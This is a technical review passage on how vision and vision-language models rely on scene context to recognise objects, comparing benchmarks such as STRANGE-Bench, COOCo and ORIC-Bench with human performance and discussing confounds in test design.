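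Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, did this with photographs of single objects on white backgrounds. They chose 73 pairs of objects that belong together but look different, such as a bicycle and a helmet, and used five photographs of each object. For each pair they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average similarity between the two related objects}}{\text{average similarity between these objects and unrelated ones}}$$

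A ratio of 1 means that the network represents a bicycle and a helmet as no more alike than a bicycle and a fork. In VGG16, the average ratio rose from slightly above 1 in the early layers to 2.01 in the last layer analysed, where the ratio for two photographs of the same kind of object was 3.05. The related objects were no more alike than unrelated ones in their pixels or edge directions, so simple visual resemblance does not explain the result. These ratios exclude two pairs with extremely high values.

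The likely cause is the training photographs, since a network can learn to link helmets with bicycles just as it learns to link cows with grass. Aminoff and colleagues found the same kind of association in all the other networks they tested, though it was weaker in deeper ones. Seijdel and colleagues similarly found that depth reduces the influence of the background.

The network's associations only roughly match people's. Across related and unrelated pairs together, the network's ratios had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's ratings of how related the two objects were. Within the related pairs, the correlation was only about 0.2. The ratios therefore distinguished related pairs, such as a bicycle and a helmet, from unrelated ones, but were poor at predicting which related pairs people would rate as closest. The experiment measured similarity, not accuracy, so it does not test Aminoff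 and colleagues' suggestion that the associations help the network to recognise objects.

Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, made the same kind of comparison between animals and places. They used pictures of six animals on neutral backgrounds and pictures of the places where those animals usually live, such as an icy landscape for the polar bear. The middle layers of four convolutional networks mainly separated animals from places. The last layers represented each animal as similar to its usual place, so the polar bear was closer to ice than to jungle.

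The researchers also scanned the brains of 19 people as they looked at the pictures. The areas of visual cortex that respond to animals or to places represented animals and places separately. A weak link between each animal and its place appeared only in frontal and parietal areas, which help control what a person does with visual information. People in the scanner had to judge how likely each picture was to occur with the one before it, so this link may partly reflect the task.

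To test whether training caused the link in networks, Bracci and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on pictures in which they controlled how often each kind of object appeared on the same background. The correlation between the network's similarities and the pairing of objects and places was 0.01 when objects appeared on random backgrounds, 0.20 when 58 per cent of the pictures followed a regular pairing, and 0.32 when all of them did. Arbitrary pairings were enough to produce the effect, so it does not require information about where animals live.

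These results complicate the test that compares an object alone with the same object in a scene. Painting the background white removes the context from the picture but leaves whatever the network learned from context in training. Jacob and colleagues found that incongruent scenes also moved a picture's representation away from the network's typical representation of the object, but only in the later layers. An incongruent background may therefore both add misleading evidence and remove evidence that the network has learned as part of the object.

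The wrong scene lowers people's accuracy too. But the brain scans suggest that people's visual systems keep object and scene more separate before combining them, which would make it easier to ignore a wrong scene.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent work shows that an unsuitable background still affects recognition, but it seldom compares models and people directly. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, which covers 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most closely related ones. People lost 13 to 21 points in the naming experiments. The ranges overlap, but people saw different pictures and saw them for less than a tenth of a second, so the overlap does not mean that models and people depend on context equally.

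Some models now recognise objects better without the scene, even when it is the object's own. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA named 62 per cent of objects in their original scenes and 71 per cent when a mask hid everything else. InternVL, another vision-language model, fell from 91 per cent in the scene to 76 per cent without it. For LLaVA the surroundings seem to have been mostly clutter, as the backgrounds were for Davenport's viewers, while InternVL got useful evidence from them, a difference that a single figure for "models" would hide.

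The closest new comparison with people concerns actions in video. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut down first-person videos until people or a model could no longer recognise the action. The model failed mainly when it lost the surrounding objects. If those were visible, it could still succeed with part of the object in use missing. People failed mainly when they could no longer see the person acting and the main action. This suggests that the model depends more on context than people do, although the researchers removed the context rather than replacing it with the wrong one.

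## Whether scale and language training remove the dependence

Most of the networks that lost accuracy in the wrong scene had learned from about a million labelled photographs or fewer. An optimist can argue that they depended on context because their training sets were small and their designs old, and that the problem will fade as models grow. This argument rests on larger image collections, attention, and training on text.

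Larger image collections contain more examples of objects outside their usual context. In COCO-Stuff, only 29 images show skis without a person. A collection a thousand times larger with the same proportions would have about 29,000, probably enough for a model to learn what skis look like by themselves. OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, learned from about 2 billion captioned images, roughly 17,000 times the number of training photographs in COCO. Web images also include shop pictures of objects on blank backgrounds.

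Attention lets a model choose which parts of a picture to use. A transformer updates its representation of each patch *i* of the picture with a weighted average of information from all patches:

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from patch *j*, and the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on what the patches contain. If a model gives all the weight to the patches that show the object, the background contributes nothing. A convolutional filter cannot do this, because its weights are the same for every picture.

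Training on text could help because captions often name an object and its setting separately. The caption "a cow on a beach" names both the animal and the place, while the label "cow" names only the animal. People also tend to mention whatever is unusual in a picture.

Gairola and colleagues list all three developments as reasons to expect newer models to depend less on context. With these developments, a model could learn to ignore the scene, but it might not. CLIP, for example, learns to match each picture to its own caption among the captions of many other pictures. If only one caption mentions skiing, the model can match it to its picture by the snowy slope alone, and gains little by also learning what skis look like.

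### Typical and atypical company in photographs

To test the expectation, Gairola and colleagues sorted photographs from COCO's validation set, which is separate from its training set, by whether they showed typical or atypical pairs of objects. Typical pairs included a skateboard with a person and a dog with a frisbee, while atypical pairs included a skateboard with a cat and a dog with a spoon. Typical pairs had to appear together in at least five training photographs, and atypical pairs in at least one. The researchers then removed some of the typical photographs to match the atypical set, which left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs.

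The researchers tested five families of models. Co-DINO is a transformer-based detector trained on labelled boxes, and Grounding DINO is a detector that also learned from text. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. To make it name objects, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained one final layer, called a linear probe, on COCO's 80 categories. CLIP and OpenCLIP match pictures to text, and LLaVA-OneVision answers questions in sentences. The table gives the typicality gaps the researchers report for the first four families.

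| Model | Score | Typicality gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 version | mAP for boxes | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, larger transformer version | mAP for boxes | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | mAP for boxes | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | mAP for names | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | mAP for names | 11.0 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the objects and rarely reports absent ones. Because the table uses different measures, it can't be used to rank the families against each other. But it shows that the gap remained in models with attention, models trained on text and models trained on billions of images.

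With fewer than 900 photographs, a difference of a point or two between models could be due to chance. The gap itself also appears in a larger set of 4,349 typical and 3,834 atypical photographs from Objects365, another labelled collection. There it was 3.5 points for Grounding DINO, 4.6 for the ResNet-50 version of Co-DINO and 7.9 for a DINOv3 that the researchers had trained further on COCO. When they sorted the COCO photographs by how often objects appear together in Objects365, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared. The size of the gap therefore depends on how researchers define which objects typically appear together.

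Some of the objects in these photographs are small or half-hidden, so the gaps do not by themselves show over-reliance on context.

### Generated scenes with up to five companions

The generated scenes in STRANGE-Bench show their objects more clearly. For each scene, Gairola and colleagues chose a main object and up to five companions, either all typical or all atypical for it. In most cases a small language model arranged them in a layout. It then wrote a caption that specified each object's position and a simple scene with everything in full view. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the scene from the caption.

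The researchers then used SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object a user names, to look for each intended object. They made up to three attempts at a scene and kept the first in which SAM 3 found all the intended objects. They used other models to check for unrequested objects, because a stray microwave, for example, would make a toaster's odd surroundings more ordinary. Of the scenes drawn, 44.6 per cent passed, leaving 5,523 scenes with 17,332 labelled objects.

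The scenes fall into 17 groups. Twelve cover typical and atypical scenes with zero to five companions. When there are no companions, only the background varies. Two more have a small main object with one companion. The last three combine objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs.

SAM 3 found every object when given its name, so at least one modern model can detect them. Human raters could name nearly all the main objects in an early version. The table shows how the typicality gap changed with the number of companions. It uses the DINOv3 that the researchers trained further on COCO and the ResNet-50 version of Co-DINO.

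| Companions | DINOv3 gap (F1) | Co-DINO gap (mAP) | Grounding DINO gap (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

With no companions, DINOv3 did about equally well against either kind of background. Adding four atypical companions lowered its score from 92.0 to 48.0. Crowding does not explain this drop, because adding four typical companions lowered the score only from 91.3 to 88.6. The linear probe on an unchanged DINOv3 had a gap of 10.8 points with no companions and 37.2 with four. The gaps of CLIP and OpenCLIP also grew with each added companion.

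Part of the growth may come from the way DINOv3 is scored. An object counts as named only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose a toaster's appearance alone gives odds of 20 to 1 for "toaster", and each unlikely object nearby divides those odds by three. The odds fall to 6.7 to 1 with one such object, 2.2 to 1 with two and 0.74 to 1 with three. The score would drop only with the third object, when the probability goes below 0.5, even though the first two also lowered it. The F1 score also counts every object in the scene, so it may fall further because each unlikely object lowers the odds for all the others.

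LLaVA-OneVision had smaller gaps, which did not grow with the number of companions. However, the researchers gave it a different task, asking it to list the objects it saw and leave out any it was unsure of, and they averaged its scores differently.

Grounding DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP all learned from text, but Grounding DINO lost little while the gaps for CLIP and OpenCLIP kept growing. Tying words to regions may therefore matter more than learning from text in general, since a detector classifies each region, while CLIP scores the whole picture at once. Grounding DINO also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to reject scenes in which it detected unintended objects.

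All these gaps concern which objects appear together. To test whether arrangement also matters, Gairola and colleagues measured how consistently each pair of objects is arranged in COCO. A rider is nearly always above a horse, for instance, while other pairs have no usual arrangement. The generated scenes do not follow these usual arrangements, so a model that relied on them should do worse on the pairs that are arranged consistently in COCO.

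The linear probe recognised 81.0 per cent of main objects in the third of pairs with the most fixed arrangements and 71.4 per cent in the third with the least fixed. Across all 86 pairs, the correlation was close to zero, and it had the opposite sign in an earlier version of the scenes. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a small effect. People, by contrast, see a lamp above a table sooner than a lamp below one.

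### More data and larger models

Larger collections contain more atypical pairs. Of the atypical pairs in STRANGE-Bench scenes with one companion, 57.5 per cent never appear together in COCO's 117,266 training photographs, compared with 32.2 per cent in Objects365, which has about 1.7 million. But these pairs are still rare. For a randomly chosen typical and atypical pair from these scenes, the typical pair has the higher NPMI in Objects365 about 99 per cent of the time. A model trained on Objects365 would encounter more atypical pairs, but it would still gain from using an object's companions as a cue.

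Gairola and colleagues compared models that differ mainly in data or mainly in size, to separate the effects of the two. The gaps in the table are averages over STRANGE-Bench scenes with zero to four companions.

| Models compared | What increases | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenCLIP | images with text: 400 million, 2 billion | 10.8, 14.7 |
| DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 | images: 1.3 million, 142 million, 1.7 billion | 19.3, 21.5, 23.9 |
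| OpenCLIP, smallest and largest tested | model size | 16.5, 11.0 |
| DINOv3, smallest and largest tested | model size | 28.1, 19.8 |

The gap was wider in the models trained on more data and narrower in the larger models. However, the models compared on data differ in more than the amount of it. The three versions of DINO were also trained in different ways, and CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained on different datasets. A gap can also widen because a model improves more on typical scenes than on atypical ones. The comparisons therefore do not establish that more data widens the gap, though they give no sign that more data narrows it.

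Results for Co-DINO on photographs agree with this. Its larger version had a gap of 5.4 points after 12 passes through COCO and 5.6 after 36. A version pretrained on Objects365 had a gap of 5.7.

The evidence that larger models do better is stronger, because the training data stayed the same. On pairs that never appear together in COCO, the score rose from 19.0 for the smallest DINOv3 to 52.8 for the largest, which still made many errors on objects that people find easy. For OpenCLIP, most of the gain came at smaller model sizes. The gap had already fallen to 11.4 points in the second-largest model named, compared with 11.0 in the largest.

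Some of OpenCLIP's gain may have come from processing images in finer detail. The smallest version divides each image into patches 32 pixels wide, and the largest into patches 14 pixels wide. A version with 16-pixel patches and about as many parameters as the smallest had a gap of 14.7 points, so smaller patches could account for about a third of the narrowing from 16.5 to 11.0 points.

### Objects that suit the scene more or less well

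Vision-language models that answer in sentences combine all three developments, so they are a good test of the optimistic view. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* covers six of them, released between 2023 and early 2025, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers started with 1,862 photographs without people or animals and used an image generator to replace one object in each. For example, they replaced a laptop in an office with objects of similar real-world size that varied in how closely they were related to offices. They also replaced the laptop with another laptop, to check whether redrawing alone made an object harder to name. The models received the object's coordinates and had to name it.

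The models' average accuracy was about 80 per cent for the original objects and for redrawn objects of the same kind. It was about 50 per cent for replacements closely related to the scene, and about 40 per cent for those moderately or weakly related to it.

The replacements came from a much wider range of objects, so they were probably harder to name in any scene, which may explain the drop from 80 to 50 per cent. A poor fit with the scene cannot explain it, because a closely related replacement belongs there. Only the further drop of about 10 points is evidence that fit matters, and that effect was inconsistent. On a related score, four of the six models did at least as well with replacements of low relatedness as with those of medium relatedness.

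The researchers then covered either the object or its surroundings with visual noise. With moderate noise on the object, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent for the original and same-kind objects, and to nearly zero for the others. The models' wrong answers tended to be objects that suited the scene, which is the kind of error an ideal observer would also make.

When the researchers added noise to the surroundings instead, the models got better at recognizing objects with little relation to the scene, and more noise helped more. The object was still clear, so the models seem to have been relying too much on the scene. But moderate noise also helped with objects that suited the scene, so part of the benefit may come from removing clutter or making the object stand out. The effect also varies between models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, hiding the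 surroundings helped LLaVA and hurt InternVL.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* also measures how much attention the smallest LLaVA-OneVision gives to an object while naming it. The model gave more attention to objects that did not suit the scene, even when it named them wrongly. The same happened with photographs of real rooms in which someone had physically placed an odd object, so the image generator did not cause the effect.

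The model's attention can shift towards an odd object, but this shift did not ensure the right answer. On average, the object received only about a fifth as much attention as its surroundings, which cover a much larger area. The object received more attention when the model answered correctly, but this correlation does not show that the attention helped, because an object that is easy to recognise might also attract more attention.

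### Unexpected objects and missing ones

Li and colleagues tested whether newer models, including GPT-5, miss unexpected objects and report expected ones that are absent. Their test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs.

To find unexpected objects, they ranked the objects in each photograph by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger half, but not the picture, and asked whether each of the smaller objects would be there. If GPT-5 answered no, the object became a candidate for a question. To find objects that were expected but absent, they picked the most similar other photograph, used CLIP to score how well the names of objects missing from the original matched that photograph, and chose the highest-scoring names. For one kitchen scene, these were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

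The table compares results with those on POPE, an earlier test of the same kind whose questions are mostly about objects that fit the scene. The score is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| Model | POPE | ORIC-Bench | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 10.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 11.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 85.0 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
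| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 13.8 |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 86.5 | 72.0 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 86.2 | 67.8 | 18.4 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 21.9 |

These are two detectors and six of the 18 vision-language models. A few of the others gave nearly the same answer to every question, so they scored low on both tests and the difference between their two scores means little.

The models in the table all score between 85 and 89 on POPE's ordinary questions, but between 65 and 80 on ORIC-Bench. The three models whose scores drop least between the two benchmarks all date from 2025. This gives some support to the view that newer models depend less on context, although Kimi-VL, also from 2025, dropped 16 points.

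When objects were present, GPT-5 found 81.5 per cent of the randomly chosen ones and 71.9 per cent of the unexpected ones. When objects were absent, it correctly answered no for 96.1 per cent of the randomly chosen ones and 84.5 per cent of the expected ones. Compared with its accuracy on randomly chosen objects, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro lost only 3.9 points on unexpected objects that were present, but 32.5 points on expected objects that were absent. It answered yes to 68 per cent of the questions in ORIC-Bench, and this tendency partly explains how it found unexpected objects.

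Size could explain some of the misses, because the unexpected objects come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Small objects make up 44.8 per cent of the objects in ORIC-Bench and 27.6 per cent in POPE. Li and colleagues compared objects within the same size band. GPT-5 found 94.3 per cent of the large objects in POPE and 84.3 per cent in ORIC-Bench. For small objects, the figures were 78.2 and 67.9 per cent. Size alone does not explain the misses, but objects can still differ in size within a band. The "large" band, for example, starts at 96 by 96 pixels, about 3 per cent of a 640 by 480 photograph. Li and colleagues also did not control for how much of each object was hidden.

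A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues had a more dramatic result, but it is harder to interpret. They kept the pictures from 50 POPE questions but changed the object each question asked about, for example from a baseball bat to a vehicle on a baseball field. Four models' scores fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, when guessing would give about 50. They argue that visual difficulty cannot be the cause because the pictures are the same, but a distant vehicle can be much harder to see than a bat in the same picture.

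The objects in ORIC-Bench also come from ordinary photographs, so many of them are only mildly unexpected. When the researchers checked 150 questions about present objects, they judged the object strongly incongruous in 82 and borderline in 65, and found errors in the other three. We cannot infer from a modest drop in performance on such objects how a model would handle a much stranger scene.

They also examined questions that the best models got wrong under all four wordings tested. Of the GPT-5 errors they classified, they attributed 25 to the kind of scene, 14 to particular accompanying objects, and 11 to a nearly complete set of objects, as when a knife and plate suggest a fork. GPT-5 may be at some disadvantage on this test, because the unexpected objects are ones GPT-5 itself rated as unlikely based on the names of the other objects.

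Qwen3-VL, which has 8 billion parameters, scored about a point higher than GPT-5. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but it is very probably much larger, so size alone did not give it an advantage on these questions. The two are the most recent general models in these tests, and both date from 2025, so the results do not cover the leading general models of 2026.

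## What atypical-placement tests reveal and where they mislead

A model can fail often on atypically placed objects and still get a good overall score, because ordinary test sets contain few of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of the images in a test are atypical, and that a model gets 90 per cent of the typical images and 60 per cent of the atypical ones right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 60 = 88.5$$

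The atypical images lower the model's overall score by only 1.5 points. A model that scored 88.5 per cent on both typical and atypical images would get the same overall score.

Scoring images with typical and atypical placements separately reveals the gap in accuracy between them, but if 5 per cent of images are atypical, a test of 1,000 contains only 50 of them. With so few, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a score of 60 per cent runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. Researchers therefore collect or make extra atypical images, but these usually differ from the typical ones in more than placement.

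### Other causes of a gap

A model can have a typicality gap without using the scene. Suppose it correctly names 90 per cent of large objects and 60 per cent of small ones, whatever surrounds them. If small objects make up a fifth of the typical images and half of the atypical ones, the model scores 84 per cent on the typical set and 75 per cent on the atypical set, a 9-point gap caused entirely by object size.

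Showing the same object at the same size in both scenes removes this problem. The gap still doesn't show whether the suitable scene helped recognition or the unsuitable one hurt it. These two invented models have the same gap for different reasons.

| | Object alone | Suitable scene | Unsuitable scene | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Model B | 80 | 95 | 80 | 15 |

The unsuitable scene causes Model A to misidentify objects that it can otherwise recognise. Model B recognises objects less well, but the unsuitable scene does not lower its accuracy on average. The suitable scene raises Model B's accuracy, as it does for an ideal observer when an object's appearance is unclear.

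An object shown alone still needs a background, which may be unfamiliar to the model, so it is worth trying several backgrounds, as *How Far Is Too Far?* does.

Some errors fit neither model in the table. Xiao and colleagues have a separate category for photographs that a network misclassifies even though it correctly classifies both the object on a random background and the background alone. A misleading background cannot explain these errors, because the network gets the right answer from the background alone. Researchers can find these cases only by comparing the network's answers image by image.

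### Four ways to build a test

Each way of building a test changes something besides placement.

| Method | What else can change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting cut-outs | edges, lighting, sharpness, objects that the cut-out covers | the same cut-out, at the same size and position, in a suitable scene |
| Rendering 3D scenes | lighting, shadows, artificial-looking materials | fixed lighting; renders matched with photographs |
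| Generating images | the object's shape and size, image quality, stray objects | size checks, human checks and a second generator |
| Selecting photographs | object size, occlusion, viewpoint, blur | typical and atypical photographs matched on these properties |

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies the control for pasting to Xiao and colleagues' pictures, comparing two pictures only if they show the same cut-out in the same place. Matching by class alone would let the objects differ. Even with the same cut-out, a white dog is easier to see on a lawn than on snow, so a careful test also needs several backgrounds of each kind. Tests that move the object, such as SI-Score, can push part of it out of the frame.

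Rendering lets researchers change one thing at a time, as Bomatter and colleagues did when they lifted a mug into the air, but lighting is harder to hold constant. *3DB* (2021) describes an experiment that placed 19 object models in 20 environments, including a workshop and a beach. The environments were panoramic images of a kind that usually lights the object as well, so a mug on the beach may differ from one in the workshop in brightness and shadow as well as background. Lighting every mug with the same panorama would remove this difference, but a mug might then look out of place because its lighting didn't match the background. A second experiment put a single coffee mug in 408 environments, enough to compare bright and dim scenes of the same kind.

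A model may also fail because a rendered object looks artificial. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) checked for this using 116 pairs of photographs and renders. The researchers found about three photographs of the real counterpart of each 3D object. To make the matching renders, they erased the real object, filled in the background and rendered the 3D object there in the same pose. If a model recognises a photograph but not its matching render, the render is probably at fault. From about 100 purchased 3D objects, the researchers had kept only 30 that looked real to people and were easy to recognise, so their results may not hold for harder objects.

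Generating images avoids the edges left by pasting, but the generator draws a new object each time. In STRANGE-Bench, Gairola and colleagues checked that objects were about the same size in typical and atypical scenes. When the number of companion objects was the same, the median share of the picture an object filled differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Average positions were also nearly the same, so a centre bias should affect both kinds of scene equally. But when the main object appeared alone, it filled 3 percentage points more of the picture on natural backgrounds than on unusual ones.

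The typical and atypical scenes also differed in other ways. The captions mentioned an unusual setting in 6 to 16 per cent of the atypical scenes and in none of the typical ones, which could widen the gap. But a fifth of the pairs in "typical" scenes with four companions did not meet the researchers' own standard for a typical pair, which probably narrows it. The first automatic check for stray or duplicate objects passed 85 per cent of images with a lone object but only 51 per cent of those with four companions, so the crowded scenes that remained may be unusually clear.

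Gairola and colleagues tested whether the gap between typical and atypical scenes depended on the generator by redrawing some scenes from the same captions with a smaller version of Stable Diffusion. In scenes with three companions, the gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points for Co-DINO and fell from 3.6 to 1.8 for Grounding DINO. The gap therefore does not depend on one generator, but its size may. Only 67 typical and 67 atypical scenes passed the checks, so chance may explain part of the changes in size.

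### How the definition of context decides which images are hard

Photographs from existing collections have real lighting and no pasted edges, but someone has to decide which ones are atypical. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, tested two definitions of atypical on the COCO-Stuff collection. The models' task was to detect whether an object was present. Both definitions select hard positives, where the object is present in an unusual context, and hard negatives, where the context is usual but the object is absent.

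The first definition looks for large things that usually accompany an object. For an object *Y* and a possible cue *C*, Madras and Zemel calculated

$$A(C,Y) = E[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ present}]$$

*A* is the share of the picture that the context *C* fills minus the share that the object *Y* fills, averaged over training photographs that contain *Y*. Suppose grass fills 40 per cent of the average cow photograph and the cows fill 15 per cent. Then *A* is 0.25, which is above the cut-off of 0.05, so grass counts as a cue for cows. A photograph of a cow is a hard positive if all such cues are missing or very small. A photograph without a cow is a hard negative if at least one cue is large.

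The second definition uses the scene's gist, or overall content. Madras and Zemel turned each photograph's five human-written captions into numerical representations, averaged them, and compared the result with the average for all training photographs that contain cows. A cow photograph with low similarity is a hard positive, and a photograph without cows but with high similarity is a hard negative. They set the cut-off so that both definitions selected the same number of images.

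The two definitions can disagree about the same picture. A picture of cows on pavement is a hard positive only under the first definition, because it has no grass but is still mainly about cows. A picture of a giraffe with a few cows behind it in a field is a hard positive only under the second. For aeroplanes, the first definition selected a picture taken inside a cabin because no sky was visible. If a model fails to recognise this aeroplane, the missing sky may be the reason, but the picture also doesn't show the wings or the outside of the fuselage.

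Madras and Zemel compared ordinary training with methods meant to make models more robust. Group DRO focuses training on whichever group of images the model currently does worst on. They defined four groups by whether the object and its strongest cue were each present. Reweighting uses the same groups but gives more weight to images from the rare ones.

For the cows on pavement, the model with ordinary training gave "cow" a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and the model trained with group DRO gave it about 50 per cent. For the cows behind the giraffe, the ordinary model gave the higher probability, about 74 per cent compared with 25 per cent for group DRO. These probabilities are calculated from the losses that Madras and Zemel report.

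The next table gives the results for hard images, averaged over 12 categories for the two sets of photographs. It also includes Waterbirds, an earlier test made by pasting land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting by group | Group DRO |
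|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pasted | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.929 |
| Photographs, missing or misleading cues | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| Photographs, unusual gist | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.849 |

Group DRO far outperforms the other methods on Waterbirds, but on photographs with an unusual gist it does no better than reweighting and only 0.023 better than ordinary training. Madras and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from how well the training groups match the test. The training groups in Waterbirds are exactly the ones that define the hard images, while an unusual gist can involve many things that the four groups leave out.

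All these scores come from one older network, a ResNet-50, so they are weak evidence of how robust current models are. Madras and Zemel also chose the 12 categories where images that were hard under the first definition raised the network's loss most. But the comparison shows how much the choice of test can affect which training method looks best.

Models that did better on hard positives also tended to do worse on hard negatives. A test that asks only about present objects could therefore give a high score to a model that answers yes too readily. Li and colleagues guard against this in ORIC-Bench by also asking about absent objects.

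### Human checks on STRANGE-Bench

A model may miss an object in a generated scene because the object is badly drawn. Gairola and colleagues had people check for this in two ways, using an earlier version of the benchmark that had one image per scene and less filtering.

In a quality audit, raters judged 330 scenes and 330 COCO photographs. The researchers excluded one of the four scene raters, who had passed every scene on three of the four criteria. The table gives the percentage of images that passed.

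| Criterion | Generated scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a real photograph | 93.4 | 99.7 |
| Main object is identifiable | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Boxes are correct | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| No unlabelled objects | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| All four | 87.1 | 95.5 |

The generated scenes were somewhat less realistic, but their main objects were just as easy to identify. Typical and atypical scenes were about equally good, which matters more for the typicality gap. With the same number of companion objects, their pass rates for identifying the main object differed by at most 1.1 points. The largest difference on any criterion was 7.8 points, for unlabelled objects, which later filtering was meant to reduce.

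The raters in this audit saw boxes around the objects, which made identification easier. In a second study, called free listing, they saw no boxes and listed every kind of object they could identify. They viewed 100 scenes that showed the main object alone on a natural background and 100 that showed it with objects that never appear with it in COCO's training photographs.

| | Main object alone | With never-co-occurring objects | Drop |
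|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv3 | 98.0% | 67.0% | 31.0 |

For the three raters counted here, the drop is about three more misses in 300 answers, so poor drawing cannot explain why DINOv3 missed a third of the main objects. By the ideal-observer criterion, an error on an object this clear is a sign of relying too much on context.

Crowding is unlikely to have caused some of the drop, even though the second set of scenes had one or two more objects in each picture. On the released benchmark, the same kind of model scored 91.0 with one typical companion and 89.2 with two, but 62.6 in scenes with objects that never co-occur. The cut-off of 0.5 for DINOv3's answers may have contributed to the drop, since people had no such limit and could list anything they thought they saw.

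The raters had no stated time limit, so their near-perfect scores do not conflict with the losses in the brief-glimpse naming experiments. Free listing shows that people can identify the objects when they have time to look, but an odd companion object may still affect recognition at a brief glance.

### Different gaps on photographs and generated scenes

The same model can have very different gaps on photographs and on generated scenes. The figures below are for models that Gairola and colleagues tested on both. The generated scenes contained zero to four companion objects.

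| Model | Gap on COCO photographs | Average gap on generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv3 | 5.5 | 22.2 |

Generated scenes are much easier for the detectors than photographs. Grounding DINO scored 57.7 on typical photographs and 93.3 on typical generated scenes, where objects are in full view. Detectors depend less on context when the object is clearly visible, and a score near 100 leaves less room for a gap between typical and atypical placements.

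DINOv3 also scored higher on typical generated scenes than on typical photographs, but it scored lower on atypical generated scenes than on atypical photographs. This may be because the object pairings in the atypical generated scenes are stranger. Every atypical pair in the photographs occurs at least once in COCO's training set, while about half of the atypical pairs in the generated scenes never occur there. DINOv3 also bases its answer on the whole picture, as CLIP does, so odd companions may affect it more than they affect the detectors.

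The photograph results also have a weakness, because the gap depends on the cut-off researchers choose between typical and atypical. Gairola and colleagues tried five cut-offs on Co-DINO.

| Share of companions taken from each end of the ranking | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, points | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 4.9 |

The gap rises and falls as the comparison becomes more extreme, from left to right, though it should grow steadily if it reflected only how unusual the companions were. The 20 per cent cut-off used for the main results gives one of the two largest gaps. Each cut-off selects different photographs and categories, and at 20 per cent, 28 of the 64 remaining categories have fewer than three atypical photographs. The gap is positive at every cut-off, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

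### What a sound test reports

In a sound test, researchers report scores on typical and atypical images separately, with the number of images and a margin of error for each. They repeat the comparison with another reasonable definition of "atypical" or another cut-off for it. If they made the images, they also report scores for the same objects alone and in suitable scenes made the same way. If they selected photographs, they report each object's size and how much of it is visible.

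People should see the same images as the model, for a stated time, and answer in the same form. STRANGE-Bench already provides much of this, including checks on size and position and results from a second generator. Its free-listing study could add scenes in which the surrounding objects are typical, keeping the number of objects the same for both people and models so that only the kind of surrounding object changes. A second group could see the images for a tenth of a second to test whether the surrounding objects that mislead DINOv3 also mislead people at a glance.

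## Training models to rely less on context

Researchers can make a model depend less on context by removing the context, or by keeping it and having the model weigh it against evidence from the object itself. Removing context lowers accuracy when an object is small or blurred, because the surroundings may then be the best evidence available. If the context is kept, the model can still misidentify an object that appears in an unusual scene.

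The typicality gap can also narrow when a model gets worse, so a better test of a remedy is whether scores on atypical placements rise without scores on typical ones falling.

Mosaic, a common training method, fails this standard. It joins four training pictures into one, so objects get neighbours from other photographs. When Gairola and colleagues trained Co-DINO this way, the gap between typical and atypical COCO photographs was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 after standard training, which only flips, crops and resizes pictures. But Mosaic produced lower scores than standard training on both typical photographs (46.1 versus 53.2) and atypical ones (39.7 versus 44.0).

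### Removing the context

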